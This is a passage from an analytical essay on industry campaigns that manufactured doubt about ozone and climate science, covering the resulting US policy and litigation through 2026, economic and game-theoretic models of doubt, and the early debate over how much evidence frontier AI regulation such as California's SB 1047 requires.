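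Farrell's result is consistent with corporate money buying influence, but donors also like to back organizations that are already well connected. Similar language is also ambiguous evidence of influence, because a reporter who quotes a think tank to refute it will use many of the same words, as will two people responding to the same treaty. The study shows that the funded groups were prominent, but showing that the money caused this would require evidence of how prominent they were before the grants.

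### From denying warming to delaying action

In a 2002 memo, the pollster Frank Luntz told Republican politicians that the scientific debate was "closing [against us] but not yet closed". He advised them to keep stressing the lack of scientific certainty, because voters who thought the science was settled would change their views on policy. As the debate closed, companies and their allies relied more on arguments that emissions cuts would cost too much, that other countries would not follow, or that new technology would solve the problem later.

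In 2009 ExxonMobil began saying publicly that it supported a carbon tax. In 2021 Greenpeace's investigative unit, Unearthed, released a secretly filmed interview in which Keith McCoy, an ExxonMobil lobbyist, said the tax was a useful talking point and was not going to happen. He also admitted that the company had fought "aggressively" against some of the science. Darren Woods, the chief executive, said the comments did not represent the company's position. McCoy thought he was talking to a recruiter and may have been boasting, but he had little reason to invent a strategy that made his employer look cynical.

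Brulle objects to this account because he thinks delay was always the aim. He made the point at least as early as his funding study, which named "delay and obfuscation" as the movement's goals in a passage quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Meet the Money Behind the Climate Denial Movement*. The 1998 plan supports him, since the team wanted to create doubt about the science in order to defeat a treaty. I think he is right about the aim, but the change of argument still matters for telling honest doubt from manufactured doubt. Temperature records can test the claim that the world is not warming, whereas the claim that a particular rule costs more than it is worth may be correct, and economists with no connection to the oil lobby sometimes make it.

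### The Energy Department's five scientists

By 2025 the American government was itself promoting doubt about how much harm warming would do. That July the Energy Department published a review of the effects of greenhouse gases on the American climate. Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who had run an oil services company, chose its five authors, all of whom were already well-known critics of mainstream climate assessments. John Christy and Roy Spencer built one of the main satellite temperature records, Judith Curry is a climatologist, Steven Koonin is a physicist who had served in Obama's Energy Department, and Ross McKitrick is an economist.

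The U.S. Department of Energy's 2025 report "A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate" accepts that carbon dioxide warms the planet. It argues that climate models exaggerate the warming, that most kinds of extreme weather in the United States show no long-term trend, and that extra carbon dioxide helps plants grow. It concludes that warming will probably do less economic damage than people commonly believe, that very aggressive emissions cuts could do more harm than good, and that American policy will have an "undetectably small" direct effect on the global climate. The report repeats almost every element of the older campaigns except denial of the greenhouse effect.

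More than 85 climate scientists, organized by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, replied in September with a review of over 400 pages. They accused the five of selecting evidence and misrepresenting published research. Some scientists whose work the five had cited also complained. Zeke Hausfather, who had tested old climate models against later temperatures and found that most did well, told Wired that the five had ignored that result and used one supplementary figure to cast doubt on models. Ben Santer, whom Seitz had attacked in 1996, also said the five had misrepresented his research. The National Academies published their own assessment the same month and called the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases "beyond scientific dispute".

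The five authors defended their approach in the report, writing that they had not tried to summarize the whole field but had concentrated on subjects that recent assessments had played down or left out. That is legitimate for a minority report, and official assessments benefit from hostile readers. Wright also said he had not influenced their conclusions. Menton (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, a blog post that supports the administration, describes the five as some of "the top people in the field". They are qualified, but their defence is weaker once an agency uses a deliberately partial review as its account of the science.

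In August 2025 the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued over how Wright had assembled the panel. They sued under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires panels that advise the government to have balanced membership and to open their meetings and records to the public. Wright disbanded the group in September, shortly after the public comment period closed, so it never officially replied to its critics as a government panel. A federal district court later found that the panel had violated the act, as opponents of the administration's climate policy noted in a court motion that Menton reproduces. The court ruled on the panel's procedure and did not settle the scientific arguments.

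Nobody has shown that any of the five wrote something he or she did not believe, and they had held similar opinions for years. Wright also put his department's name on the report. Tests for concealed funding and private knowledge therefore reveal little here. The selection of the five looks more like an organized campaign. A minister can produce a report that casts doubt without asking anybody to lie, by inviting only people whose doubts he already knows, and the administration had an immediate use for this one.

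### The end of the endangerment finding

In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled in Massachusetts v. EPA that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. Two years later the EPA formally determined that they endanger public health and welfare. This endangerment finding became the legal basis for limits on vehicle emissions. On the day the Energy Department released its report, the EPA proposed to repeal the finding and relied on the report for part of its case.

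The EPA completed the repeal on 12 February 2026, also abolishing all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. By then its argument was mainly legal. According to Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*, the agency claimed that the Clean Air Act does not let it regulate vehicles to address "global climate change concerns". It cited two recent Supreme Court decisions that narrowed agencies' powers. According to the motion that Menton quotes, the agency "purported to eschew reliance" on the five scientists.

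So the administration used the scientific argument in public but largely dropped it before it had to defend the repeal in court. One possible reason is the panel's legal trouble. Another is that a legal victory would last longer, since a later administration could answer a scientific argument with a new review. Experts told Nilsen (2026), in *19 years ago, the Supreme Court told EPA it could regulate climate*, that only Congress could restore the agency's authority if the Supreme Court accepts its reading of the law.

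The EPA kept one argument that depends partly on evidence. It said that regulating vehicles would be "futile" because doing so would barely change the climate. Every government could say the same about its own cars, so the EPA is using the free-rider problem as a reason for repeal. Opponents complain more specifically that the agency replaced its analysis between the proposal and the final rule, using methods and data it had not previously disclosed.

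The government was now more willing than the oil industry's own trade association, the API, to act on the doubt that the industry had helped to spread in the 1990s. Nilsen reports that the API and other major industry groups had not fought to kill the finding, because separate state laws and a wave of lawsuits might replace federal rules. Jody Freeman, a Harvard law professor who had advised President Obama, thought that industry would prefer "a weak EPA with weak regulation".

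Seventeen health and environmental groups sued in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., on 18 February, and a coalition that included 24 states followed in March. Menton (2026) reports in *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* that in April the court set deadlines for preliminary motions but none for the main arguments. He suspects that the judges will let the case drag on, perhaps until a Democratic administration could take office in 2029, and that the opponents' motions are probably meant to buy a few months. He may be right about the motions, but the repeal stays in force while the case is pending. In July many of the opponents asked the court to pause the case for 30 days so that the EPA could redo its futility analysis. Lotshaw (2026) reports in *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Nix Of GHG Endangerment Finding* that on 5 October the judges refused a group of young plaintiffs' request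 to suspend the repeal during the litigation.

### What courts have decided about deception

Courts have so far seldom reached the question of whether oil companies deceived the public.

New York's attorney general brought the only American case of this kind against an oil company that a court has so far decided after a trial. The claim was narrow. The state alleged that ExxonMobil had misled investors by telling them it planned for one future cost of carbon regulation while using lower figures internally. After the trial in 2019, Justice Barry Ostrager ruled that the state had failed to prove that the company had made any statement that would have misled a reasonable investor, even though the law did not require proof of intent. But Ostrager stressed that this was "a securities fraud case, not a climate change case", and he did not decide whether Mobil's and ExxonMobil's advertisements had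 misled newspaper readers about the science.

Since 2017 nearly 60 state and local governments have sued energy companies for damage they attribute to climate change, according to National Law Review's *Future of Climate Liability Litigation Up in the Air in Suncor*. Most of the suits have been tied up for years in disputes over whether a state court may hear them. The plaintiffs describe their cases as ordinary claims about deceptive selling. The companies reply that the harm comes from worldwide emissions, which only federal law can govern. The supreme courts of Colorado and Hawaii agreed with the plaintiffs, while Maryland's supreme court and a federal appeals court in New York agreed with the companies. The Maryland court dismissed three suits in 2026, and Justice Brynja Booth wrote that "no amount of creative pleading" could hide an attempt to regulate global conduct, according to National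 Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder Brings Future of State Climate Litigation Before Supreme Court*.

The US Supreme Court took up the disagreement in a suit that the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, brought in 2018 against ExxonMobil and the Canadian company Suncor. At the hearing on 5 October 2026, Boulder's lawyer told the justices, "This case is not about emissions. It's about deception and about producers." Justice Elena Kagan compared the suit with those against tobacco and opioid companies and called it "Chapter 3", according to Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Justices Skeptical of Big Oil Bid to 'Escape Trial'* (2026). Common Dreams is a progressive outlet, and its headline made the hearing sound better for Boulder than it was. Drugmand's *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* (2026) reports that Justice Brett Kavanaugh saw a "wall of precedents" limiting what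 states may do about pollution from elsewhere.

The companies have a serious point about causation. Boulder has to connect misleading statements to extra fuel use, the fuel to extra emissions, the emissions to a changed climate and the climate to damage in Colorado, as National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder County* explains. Boulder could fail to prove any of these steps even if a jury found that the companies had lied. Tobacco plaintiffs had a shorter chain to prove, from the advertisement to the smoker to the illness. But the companies' argument concerns what a trial would show, and they are asking the court to prevent the trial.

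The justices may decide very little. Several, including Clarence Thomas, asked whether the case had come too early. Justice Samuel Alito, who owns shares in an oil company, is not taking part, so the other eight could split evenly. A tie would leave the Colorado ruling in place without settling the question for other states. Some lawyers think the EPA's repeal weakens the companies' claim that the Clean Air Act leaves no room for state suits, according to Mondaq's *Climate Change and State Authority*, which predicted a ruling before July 2027. The court had not ruled by 20 November, when *How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules* (Andrée, Christensen and Paul, 2026) described the decision as still to come.

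Lower courts have meanwhile ruled both ways. On 8 October a New York appeals court unanimously upheld the dismissal of New York City's consumer protection suit against ExxonMobil, Shell and BP (Bahn, Solorzano and Poncia, 2026, *Enviro Marketing Lessons From NY Greenwashing Ruling*). New York State had tried to avoid the issue of deception with a 2024 law that charged large fossil fuel producers $75 billion for adapting to climate change, whatever they had told the public. Two federal judges struck it down, one on 31 August and the other on 23 September (Mondaq, *Second Decision To Block New York Climate Change Superfund Act Issued*).

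In Oregon, Multnomah County is seeking more than $51 billion over the 2021 heatwave and other harms. Multnomah County (2026) announced that on 2 November Judge Adele Ridenour had rejected all but one of more than 20 motions to dismiss from the defendants. Capital Chronicle's *Oregon judge allows Multnomah County climate lawsuit against fossil fuel giants* reports her reasoning that the county wanted damages for lies told to Oregonians, not for the pollution itself. The companies have another motion pending under a state law against suits meant to silence critics. They argue, in effect, that their statements about climate were protected speech. That defence deserves consideration, because a rule broad enough to punish any company that doubts a scientific finding would also punish companies that turn out to be right.

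A court has refused a request to end Honolulu's suit before trial, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Review of Boulder Case Could Shape the Future of Climate*. The District of Columbia is suing ExxonMobil, Shell, BP and Chevron under a consumer law that it contends does not require proof that anyone was harmed. In June, Chevron asked the court to exclude the statements on its website, according to National Law Review's *New Salvo in Climate Litigation* (2026).

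The Massachusetts attorney general's office, which has been suing ExxonMobil since 2019, included previously undisclosed papers about the company's internal deliberations in court filings reported on 7 October, according to Kusnetz (2026), in *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil*. Papers of this kind could help show what the people who approved the advertisements believed, which the published collections leave open. But the state chose them to support its case, and ExxonMobil will have a chance to put them in context.

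Two Native American tribes in Washington State have the first scheduled trial date. They accuse Exxon, Chevron and other companies of playing down the dangers of fossil fuels for decades. The judge set the trial for February 2028, although the companies had asked for October 2029 (Riley, 2026, *Oil Titans Denied 2029 Trial Date In Wash. Tribes' Climate Suits*). On 24 November an appeals court official refused to let the companies challenge the case early (Adlin, 2026, *Oil Titans Lose Quick Appeal Bid In Wash. Tribal Climate Case*).

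## How much the doubt campaigns changed government decisions

Showing that the doubt campaigns changed government decisions means tracing a message to a minister's belief, and that belief to a vote or a treaty. Boulder faces a similar problem in having to prove that misleading statements made people burn more fuel. One account holds that doubt kept governments from seeing what they stood to gain by acting. A competing account holds that the United States would have gained more than it spent by cutting CFCs even if no other country joined in, but not by cutting carbon dioxide, so Washington would have made much the same choices without the campaigns.

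### What each treaty was worth to the United States

Sunstein (2007), an American law professor, argued for the second account in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*. He compared estimates of each treaty's costs and benefits to the United States. The ozone figures are EPA estimates taken from a book by the economist Scott Barrett. The Kyoto figures come from the economist William Nordhaus, who had served on the National Academy's 1983 committee, and his co-author Joseph Boyer. The amounts below are in billions of dollars, at 1985 prices for ozone and 1990 prices for Kyoto.

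| Choice | US benefits | US costs | Net | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 | $170 |
| United States makes the Montreal cuts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 | $65 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 12 | 325 | −313 | $0.04 |
| United States makes the Kyoto cuts alone | 0 | 325 | −325 | $0 |

The benefits of cutting CFCs come from better health. The EPA projected that without controls, skin cancer would kill more than five million Americans by 2165, and that a 50 percent cut in CFCs would reduce the deaths to about 200,000. Suppose the United States would get these benefits only if the ozone theory was right. It would then gain from cutting alone as long as its government gave the theory more than a 1.5 percent chance of being right. In the two-country example, a campaign could stop a government from acting alone by keeping its estimate below 25 percent.

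The United States still had good reason to want a treaty. American cuts alone would have reduced the projected ozone loss in 2050 from 15.7 percent to 10.4 percent, while a treaty would have reduced it to 1.9 percent. By 2100, growing use of ozone-depleting chemicals elsewhere would have cancelled almost all the benefit of the American cuts, leaving a loss of 49 percent instead of 50.

Nordhaus and Boyer calculated that the Kyoto treaty's benefits would have had to be 27 times as large to cover its cost to the United States. They accepted that emissions warm the planet, but calculated that the treaty would lower the temperature in 2100 by only 0.03 °C, because developing countries had no limits, past emissions would go on causing warming, and the targets were only slightly below 1990 levels. They also expected less damage in the United States than in most other countries. A senator who was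 certain that humans were causing warming could still have voted against the treaty because of these figures.

Sunstein argued that senators had a rough sense of the amounts, though he did not claim they had studied such tables. In his view, this explains why a Republican president backed one treaty and a Democratic president never submitted the other to the Senate.

### Whether the campaigns shaped the Kyoto figures

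The argument depends on perceived costs and benefits, which the campaigns were trying to change. Nordhaus and Boyer published their table in 2000, so no senator can have relied on it in the 95 to 0 vote in 1997.

Cost forecasts from around the time of the treaty differed greatly. An early Clinton administration analysis put the rise in the average family's energy bill at $70 to $110 a year. The industry-funded study that the GCC circulated in 1998 put the annual cost at $2,700 per household, at least 24 times as much, and projected the loss of 2.4 million jobs. Sunstein calls those figures "wildly inflated" but notes that they received wide publicity. By then, the coalition had been promoting one-sided cost estimates for almost a decade.

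This objection is strong on public perception but weaker against the $325 billion estimate, which came from academic economists. That estimate assumed that developed countries could trade emission permits among themselves. With worldwide trading the cost fell to $91 billion, still more than seven times the estimated benefit, and without any trading it rose to $852 billion. High forecasts came from government as well as industry. A Department of Energy study projected that electricity prices would rise by 20 to 86 percent by 2010.

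The benefit estimates are more open to dispute, because most of the benefits are far in the future and economists disagree about how heavily to discount them. At 1 percent a year, harm worth $1 trillion a century from now counts as about $370 billion today, while at 5 percent it counts as less than $8 billion. The EPA used a relatively low rate for ozone, and Sunstein accepts that a lower rate for climate could raise the benefits dramatically. The choice of discount rate may therefore explain part of the gap between the two treaties.

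Other economists reached different answers for the world as a whole. Barrett (1998), in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*, calculated that the total benefits of the Kyoto reductions should exceed the costs if countries made the cheapest cuts first, but warned that the treaty might still prove very costly. Shogren (1999), in *Benefits & Costs of Kyoto*, thought the size of both "depends on what you choose to believe". The environmental lawyer Daniel Magraw (2008), responding to a shorter version of Sunstein's article (Sunstein 2008), objected that cost-benefit analysis is unreliable and that governments also act on other considerations. He added that far more activities cause climate change than cause ozone loss, so the measures needed are much broader. This last point supports part of the cost explanation, because broader measures usually cost more.

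The $12 billion also measures the value of one weak treaty, not of acting on climate change in general. Benefits might have been larger if Kyoto had led to stricter agreements that included China and India, as Montreal led to a full phase-out. American negotiators had wanted an even weaker treaty, asking to hold emissions at existing levels, wait ten years and use 1995 as the base year. If the campaigns made them more cautious, the campaigns also helped reduce the benefits that economists later found too small. But other governments rejected most of these requests, and developing countries had their own reasons for refusing limits.

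One of the Senate's 1997 conditions for a climate treaty was that developing countries accept commitments within the same period as the United States. The Montreal Protocol had no such requirement. It let developing countries increase their use of CFCs for ten years before making a 50 percent cut over the next ten, and the Senate approved it unanimously. So the exemption of poor countries cannot have been a sufficient reason to reject a treaty. It became one when the treaty was expensive and a coalition of companies was campaigning on the issue, and the vote does not show whether the expense or the campaign mattered more.

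### How selective evidence can mislead a careful reader

Cost-benefit tables take a government's beliefs as given. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) modelled how a lobby could change those beliefs using only genuine research. In their computer simulations, scientists compare an old option that succeeds half the time with a new one that succeeds slightly more often, such as 55 percent of the time. The scientists know only that the new option is either slightly better or slightly worse than the old one. They run trials, share results with some of their colleagues and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence.

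Policymakers in the model run no trials and start out sceptical of the new option. They hear directly from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who sees every result but passes on only those that happen to favour the old option. Nobody falsifies anything, yet in many simulations the policymakers become nearly certain of the false conclusion while the scientists agree on the true one.

This follows from the model's assumptions. If each study has ten trials, the average study produces 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, a margin of one in favour of the truth. But by chance about 26 percent of studies point the wrong way, by an average margin of three. With 20 scientists testing the new option, about five studies each round point the wrong way, and their margins add up to about 16. In this model only the total margin matters. A policymaker who hears directly from ten scientists receives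 margins of 10 for the truth and 16 against it, and moves further from the truth every round. One who hears from all 20 receives 20 for and 16 against, and slowly reaches the right answer.

Larger studies are better protection. With 100 trials in each study, the average margin rises to ten while the total for wrong-way studies stays at about 16, so a policymaker needs to hear from only two scientists. A propagandist who pays for research should run the smallest studies possible. With enough money for 1,000 trials, the propagandist could run them one at a time and publish only the 450 or so failures. Weatherall and colleagues found that passing on other people's results often works better, because it costs less and is harder to detect.

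ExxonMobil's advertisement about the Sargasso Sea in 2000 used the same method, since its temperatures were real but unrepresentative.

Weatherall and colleagues also replaced the propagandist with a journalist who tries to be fair by reporting one result for each side. Policymakers who relied on this journalist always moved towards the truth, but in many cases much more slowly than those whose journalist picked two results at random, and never faster. American broadcasters followed a similar rule from 1949 to 1987, which required them to present controversial subjects in a balanced way.

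The model's policymakers are probably easier to fool than real ones, because they never ask why one source always sends them the same kind of result. Weatherall and colleagues accept that a model cannot prove that the tobacco campaign worked this way, and rely on historians for that. On climate, governments also had a defence against selective evidence, because the IPCC assessed the whole literature for them, which in the model's terms let them hear from every scientist. This may be why the GCC put so much effort into discrediting Chapter 8. A minister who no longer trusted the assessment would have to rely on a few advisers and on whatever lobbyists sent.

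### When doubt is worth paying for

Bramoullé and Orset (2015), in *Manufacturing Doubt*, worked out how much doubt a profit-seeking industry would pay to create. In their model, the government means well but regulates according to what citizens believe. The industry can pay for reports that its product is safe, and citizens give each report as much weight as an independent experiment.

In one numerical example, the industry does nothing while scientists put the probability of harm below 0.3. Above that level, it buys just enough reports to keep citizens' estimate at 0.3. By the model's formula, this takes the equivalent of 1.4 reports when scientists' estimate is 0.5 and about five when it is 0.9. When scientists' estimate reaches 0.97, the industry stops buying reports, and citizens' estimate jumps from 0.3 to 0.97. The industry stops because the first few reports hardly change the minds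 of people who are almost certain, so it would have to pay for about seven before getting much in return.

The model therefore predicts that spending on doubt rises as the science gets stronger, then reverses abruptly. DuPont's behaviour in March 1988 looks like this, as it went from rejecting deep cuts to announcing a phase-out in under three weeks. But DuPont had already accepted a limit on CFCs in 1986, and the model leaves out the profit it expected from substitutes. Climate fits less well. The GCC was still blaming natural causes in 1999, four years after the IPCC had found a human influence. Either doubt campaigns cost little enough to be worth funding even when scientists were very certain, or the companies were responding to something other than scientists' beliefs.

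Bramoullé and Orset suspect that an industry that gives up on persuading citizens would turn to lobbying politicians. In 1997 the coalition shifted its focus from climate science to senators and family budgets, which is at least consistent with that.

Bramoullé and Orset also found that a government that bases regulation on public opinion may have a bad reason to pay for research. If citizens feel better when reassured, the government may fund studies because uncertain results give the industry more room to reassure them. The published version, *Manufacturing doubt* (Bramoullé and Orset, 2018), found that an independent funding agency limits the damage. American governments of the early 1990s did prefer more research to binding targets, but that does not show they had this motive, because governments also fund research to find out what is true.

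The model has only one country, and its government would adopt the right policy as soon as its citizens held correct beliefs. This describes tobacco reasonably well but carbon dioxide much less well, because a fully informed government may still wait for other countries to act.

### Which uncertainty breaks up cooperation

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) used laboratory experiments to study the problem with several parties. Ordinary climate negotiations are a prisoner's dilemma. But if everyone knows what level of emissions will trigger a catastrophe, each country may do best by making its share of the cuts, provided the others make theirs. In the experiments, players who knew the threshold almost always avoided crossing it, even when they did not know how bad the consequences would be. When they did not know the threshold, they were back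 in a prisoner's dilemma and cooperation broke down. They pledged less than they had proposed and contributed less than they had pledged.

A made-up case shows the reason. Ten countries will suffer a catastrophe unless they cut emissions by a total of 100 units. A country pays $1 billion for each unit it cuts, and the catastrophe would cost each country $20 billion. If nine countries each cut ten units, the tenth can avoid a $20 billion loss by spending $10 billion, so it cuts the last ten units.

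If the catastrophe is equally likely to cost each country $10 billion or $30 billion, the expected loss is still $20 billion, and the tenth country still makes its cut. But if the loss is known to be $20 billion and the threshold could lie anywhere between 50 and 150 units, cutting one more unit reduces the risk by one percentage point. That is worth $0.2 billion to the country that pays $1 billion for it, so the country stops cutting. The ten countries together would gain $2 billion from the same cut, so they face a prisoner's dilemma.

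In this example, cooperation survives if the range is narrower than 20 units, for instance from 95 to 105. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg tested a dividing line of this kind in the laboratory. They predicted that groups would succeed when uncertainty was below the line and fail when it was above it, and the results strongly supported the prediction.

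Doubt about the severity of climate change can undo an agreement if it lowers the expected loss. In the example, uncertainty about severity made no difference because the average stayed the same. If a campaign convinces each government that there is only a 40 percent chance of any harm at all, the expected loss falls to $8 billion, less than the $10 billion cost of taking part, and the agreement collapses even though everyone knows where the threshold is. Barrett (2012), in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, similarly concluded in theory that treaties usually achieve only modest cuts when avoiding a catastrophe brings a smaller net benefit. CFC makers and the GCC used uncertainty almost entirely as a reason to expect less harm.

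Uncertainty about where a threshold lies would have existed without the doubt campaigns. Governments promised in 1992 to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate without saying how much would be dangerous, and nobody could have told them exactly. Climate Central reports Barrett's view that countries would have to reduce this uncertainty almost to zero, which he considers impossible. If he is right, a well-informed world without lobbyists would still have had trouble agreeing on deep cuts. The experiments cannot show how much trouble, because players accept the odds they are given, while governments argue over the odds and hear from people paid to dispute them.

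The ozone talks contain a rough parallel. In 1985 American negotiators argued for immediate action by stressing a worst case, a new theory that ozone could suddenly collapse. European leaders accused them of "scare-mongering", and governments did not agree on binding limits on CFCs that year. Two years later they agreed on the Montreal Protocol without settling the point at which such a collapse might begin. The United States would have gained from cuts anyway, and the treaty threatened trade sanctions against countries that did not comply, while Kyoto had no comparable penalty.

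### Europe and America change places

The climate doubt campaigns put most of their effort into the United States, which did not ratify Kyoto, while European governments did. This contrast is weaker evidence that the campaigns worked than it seems, because the American and European positions had been reversed on ozone. Britain, which had a large CFC producer and valuable exports, led the public opposition to controls, and in 1987 the European Community wanted a freeze when the Americans proposed a 95 percent reduction.

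Sunstein attributes both positions to cost. He notes that several governments had already made much of the reduction they promised when they signed the Kyoto Protocol. Russia had to keep its emissions at or below their 1990 level, and by 1997 economic troubles had cut them to 70 percent of it. Germany's emissions were 10 percent below 1990, largely because East German industry had collapsed after reunification. Britain's were down 5 percent.

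Sunstein overstates how easy earlier reductions made the Kyoto targets for Germany and Britain. He compares those reductions with the European Union's common target of 8 percent, but his own later table lists the two countries' shares of the joint effort as 21 percent for Germany and 12.5 percent for Britain. Both still had substantial cuts to make in 1997. Cost is a weaker explanation for Canada and Japan, which each accepted a 6 percent cut and ratified. By 2003 Canada's emissions had instead risen by 24 percent and Japan's by 13 percent. Sunstein suspects that some countries treated their targets as aspirations because nobody would punish them for missing them. Leaders could also gain credit at home by signing. His explanation may be right, but it implies that domestic politics could outweigh national cost, so a campaign that changed domestic politics could have mattered in Washington.

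Ratification was also harder in the United States than in most countries, because 34 senators can block a treaty. A campaign that would have achieved little against a European government with a parliamentary majority could succeed in the Senate. Comparing the United States with Europe therefore cannot isolate the effect of the doubt campaigns.

The European position on ozone is better evidence that doubt can keep a country from seeing its own interests. European governments called the science speculative while the EPA was finding enormous health benefits for Americans from protecting the ozone layer. If the benefits for Europeans were nearly as large, their governments were giving up a great deal by waiting, and Sunstein allows that they may not have understood their own costs and benefits. Industry warnings about lost jobs and the indifference of European voters also contributed to the delay,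 along with doubts about the chemistry.

Part of the delay on ozone in the United States came from a change in the scientific estimates. The Academy had lowered its estimate of ozone loss, for reasons unrelated to the industry's publicity. Soon afterward, members of the American delegation to the international talks said that if they had known in 1977 what they knew in 1982, they would not have banned CFC aerosols.

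### Where doubt could have made a difference

The two-country example helps narrow down which decisions the campaigns could have affected. For a government acting alone, a cut that costs less than 7.3 is worth making even if the government discounts the finding, and a cut that costs more than 20 is not worth making even if it accepts the finding. Doubt can change the government's choice only if the cost falls in between. With a treaty, the range is wider and higher, from 14.5 to 40, because each country also benefits from the other's cut.

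Replacing CFCs in spray cans was cheap, and customers and regulators went ahead with it despite the campaign. Kyoto would have been expensive for the United States if Nordhaus and Boyer were roughly right. *Estimates of the Costs of Kyoto-Marrakesh Versus the McKibbin-Wilcoxen Blueprint* (2004) describes the treaty as already dead in the United States before President Bush withdrew, and Sunstein doubts that any president could have persuaded the Senate to ratify it in those years. On that evidence, doubt about the science probably did not decide this treaty's fate.

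The doubt campaigns are more likely to have changed decisions with moderate costs than those with very low or high costs. They include whether to restrict CFCs in refrigeration and foams before 1985, when DuPont had stopped its work on substitutes, and the American choice between voluntary and mandatory limits on carbon dioxide in 1993. In 1996, after the IPCC's second assessment, the American government stopped using scientific uncertainty as an argument against binding targets and endorsed one. This suggests that scientific doubt had held policy back to some degree, although officials who disliked the cost also had an interest in giving doubt as their reason.

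Nobody can cleanly separate the influence of doubt from that of cost, because the same organizations made both arguments to the same audience at the same time. A senator who had heard for eight years that the science was weak and action ruinously expensive did not have to say which argument had persuaded him. Bush gave both reasons in 2001. Governments also watched one another, so if the campaigns slowed the United States, they may have made other governments less willing to act too. Comparing countries would then understate the campaigns' effect.

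Delay also changed the costs. The EPA's $21 billion cost estimate for the Montreal Protocol proved too high because companies developed substitutes faster and more cheaply than expected once governments had made it clear that CFCs would be phased out. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated the cost of the Kyoto cuts for an economy that had received no such signal in the 1990s. If mandatory limits had begun in 1993, some of the research and investment that made later cuts cheaper might have come earlier, and the American cost of Kyoto might have been well below $325 billion. How far below depends on what inventions the limits would have prompted.

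## The dispute over how much evidence AI rules need, 2023 to 2026

CFCs and carbon dioxide were already building up in the air when governments argued about them. Lawmakers first proposed to regulate frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, before the gravest harms that some researchers expect from it had happened. For example, someone might use a model to make a biological weapon, or developers might lose control of one. A government that acts to prevent these harms is relying on a forecast, and people with no stake in the industry disagree about how good the forecast has to be.

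### California's vetoed bill

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers of advanced models to give the state attorney general their safety plans and to be able to shut down any model they directly controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. On the industry's advice, Wiener dropped a proposed oversight office and a penalty for perjury. Bustamante, writing in a European legal newsletter, reports that the two chambers then passed the bill by 48 to 16 and 30 to 9.

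Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) lists eight of the state's Democrats in Congress, Google and the open-source organization Mozilla among the opponents of SB 1047. *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), published by the technology trade group NetChoice, objects that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse".

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote in a letter to Wiener that there was "little scientific evidence of harm" in the form of mass casualties or weapons created with advanced models (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She also objected that the bill tied liability to safety tests that nobody had yet standardized, and that it largely ignored well-documented harms such as discrimination and non-consensual deepfakes.

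Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he said that any rule should rest on "empirical evidence and science", but he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action". He objected mainly that the bill selected models by their cost and the computing power used to train them, although a small specialized model might be just as dangerous. In a statement on the California State Senate website, Wiener rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis and said that companies' voluntary commitments "are not enforceable".

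Transformer, an AI news site, noticed a sudden rise in calls for "evidence-based policy" around this time. It thought many of the people making these calls doubted that AI would ever cause a catastrophe and meant that governments should not act on such risks until researchers had learned more.

### The case for waiting

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil* that "the whole idea of estimating the probability of AGI risk is not meaningful", because there is no past data for calibrating a prediction. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, would match people at almost all mental tasks.) They also rejected the precautionary principle, which favours restricting an activity that might be catastrophic before anyone has proved the danger. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes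 the passage to argue against it.

In the two-country example, Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone can estimate p. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire because thousands of houses have burned, but nobody has a record of societies that built AGI. This is a good objection to a minister who quotes a 10 percent risk of disaster as if somebody had measured it. It doesn't settle what the minister should do, because a government that does nothing also behaves as though p were low.

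Their position also leaves room for some rules. Narayanan was one of seventeen researchers who argued in a 2024 article that the risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy". Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, asked for more restraint. He wanted governments to keep existing rules until they understood AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond that of older computer systems.

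A separate argument is that early rules can do harm even when the danger is real. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that lawmakers cannot learn enough about a fast-moving technology to write detailed rules for it. He also argues that the largest companies have the most to gain from shaping such rules, so the rules tend to protect them from smaller rivals, and agencies then find the rules too cumbersome to update. He prefers to rely on the general law of negligence, fraud and contract, which courts adapt case by case. Google's opposition to SB 1047 is awkward for his argument, since he would expect Google to benefit from regulation, but a large company can oppose one bill and still benefit from another.

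Expert opinion was also divided. The International AI Safety Report of 2025, written by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found clear evidence of harm from scams, biased systems and sexual images made without consent. It found growing but unclear evidence of risk from AI-enabled biological attacks, hacking and loss of control. Some experts thought such risks were decades away, while others thought society-wide harm could come within months. The climate assessment that governments had in 1995 reached a joint conclusion on the main question, but the equivalent AI assessment in 2025 reported a disagreement that nobody had needed to manufacture.

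### Rules that produce evidence

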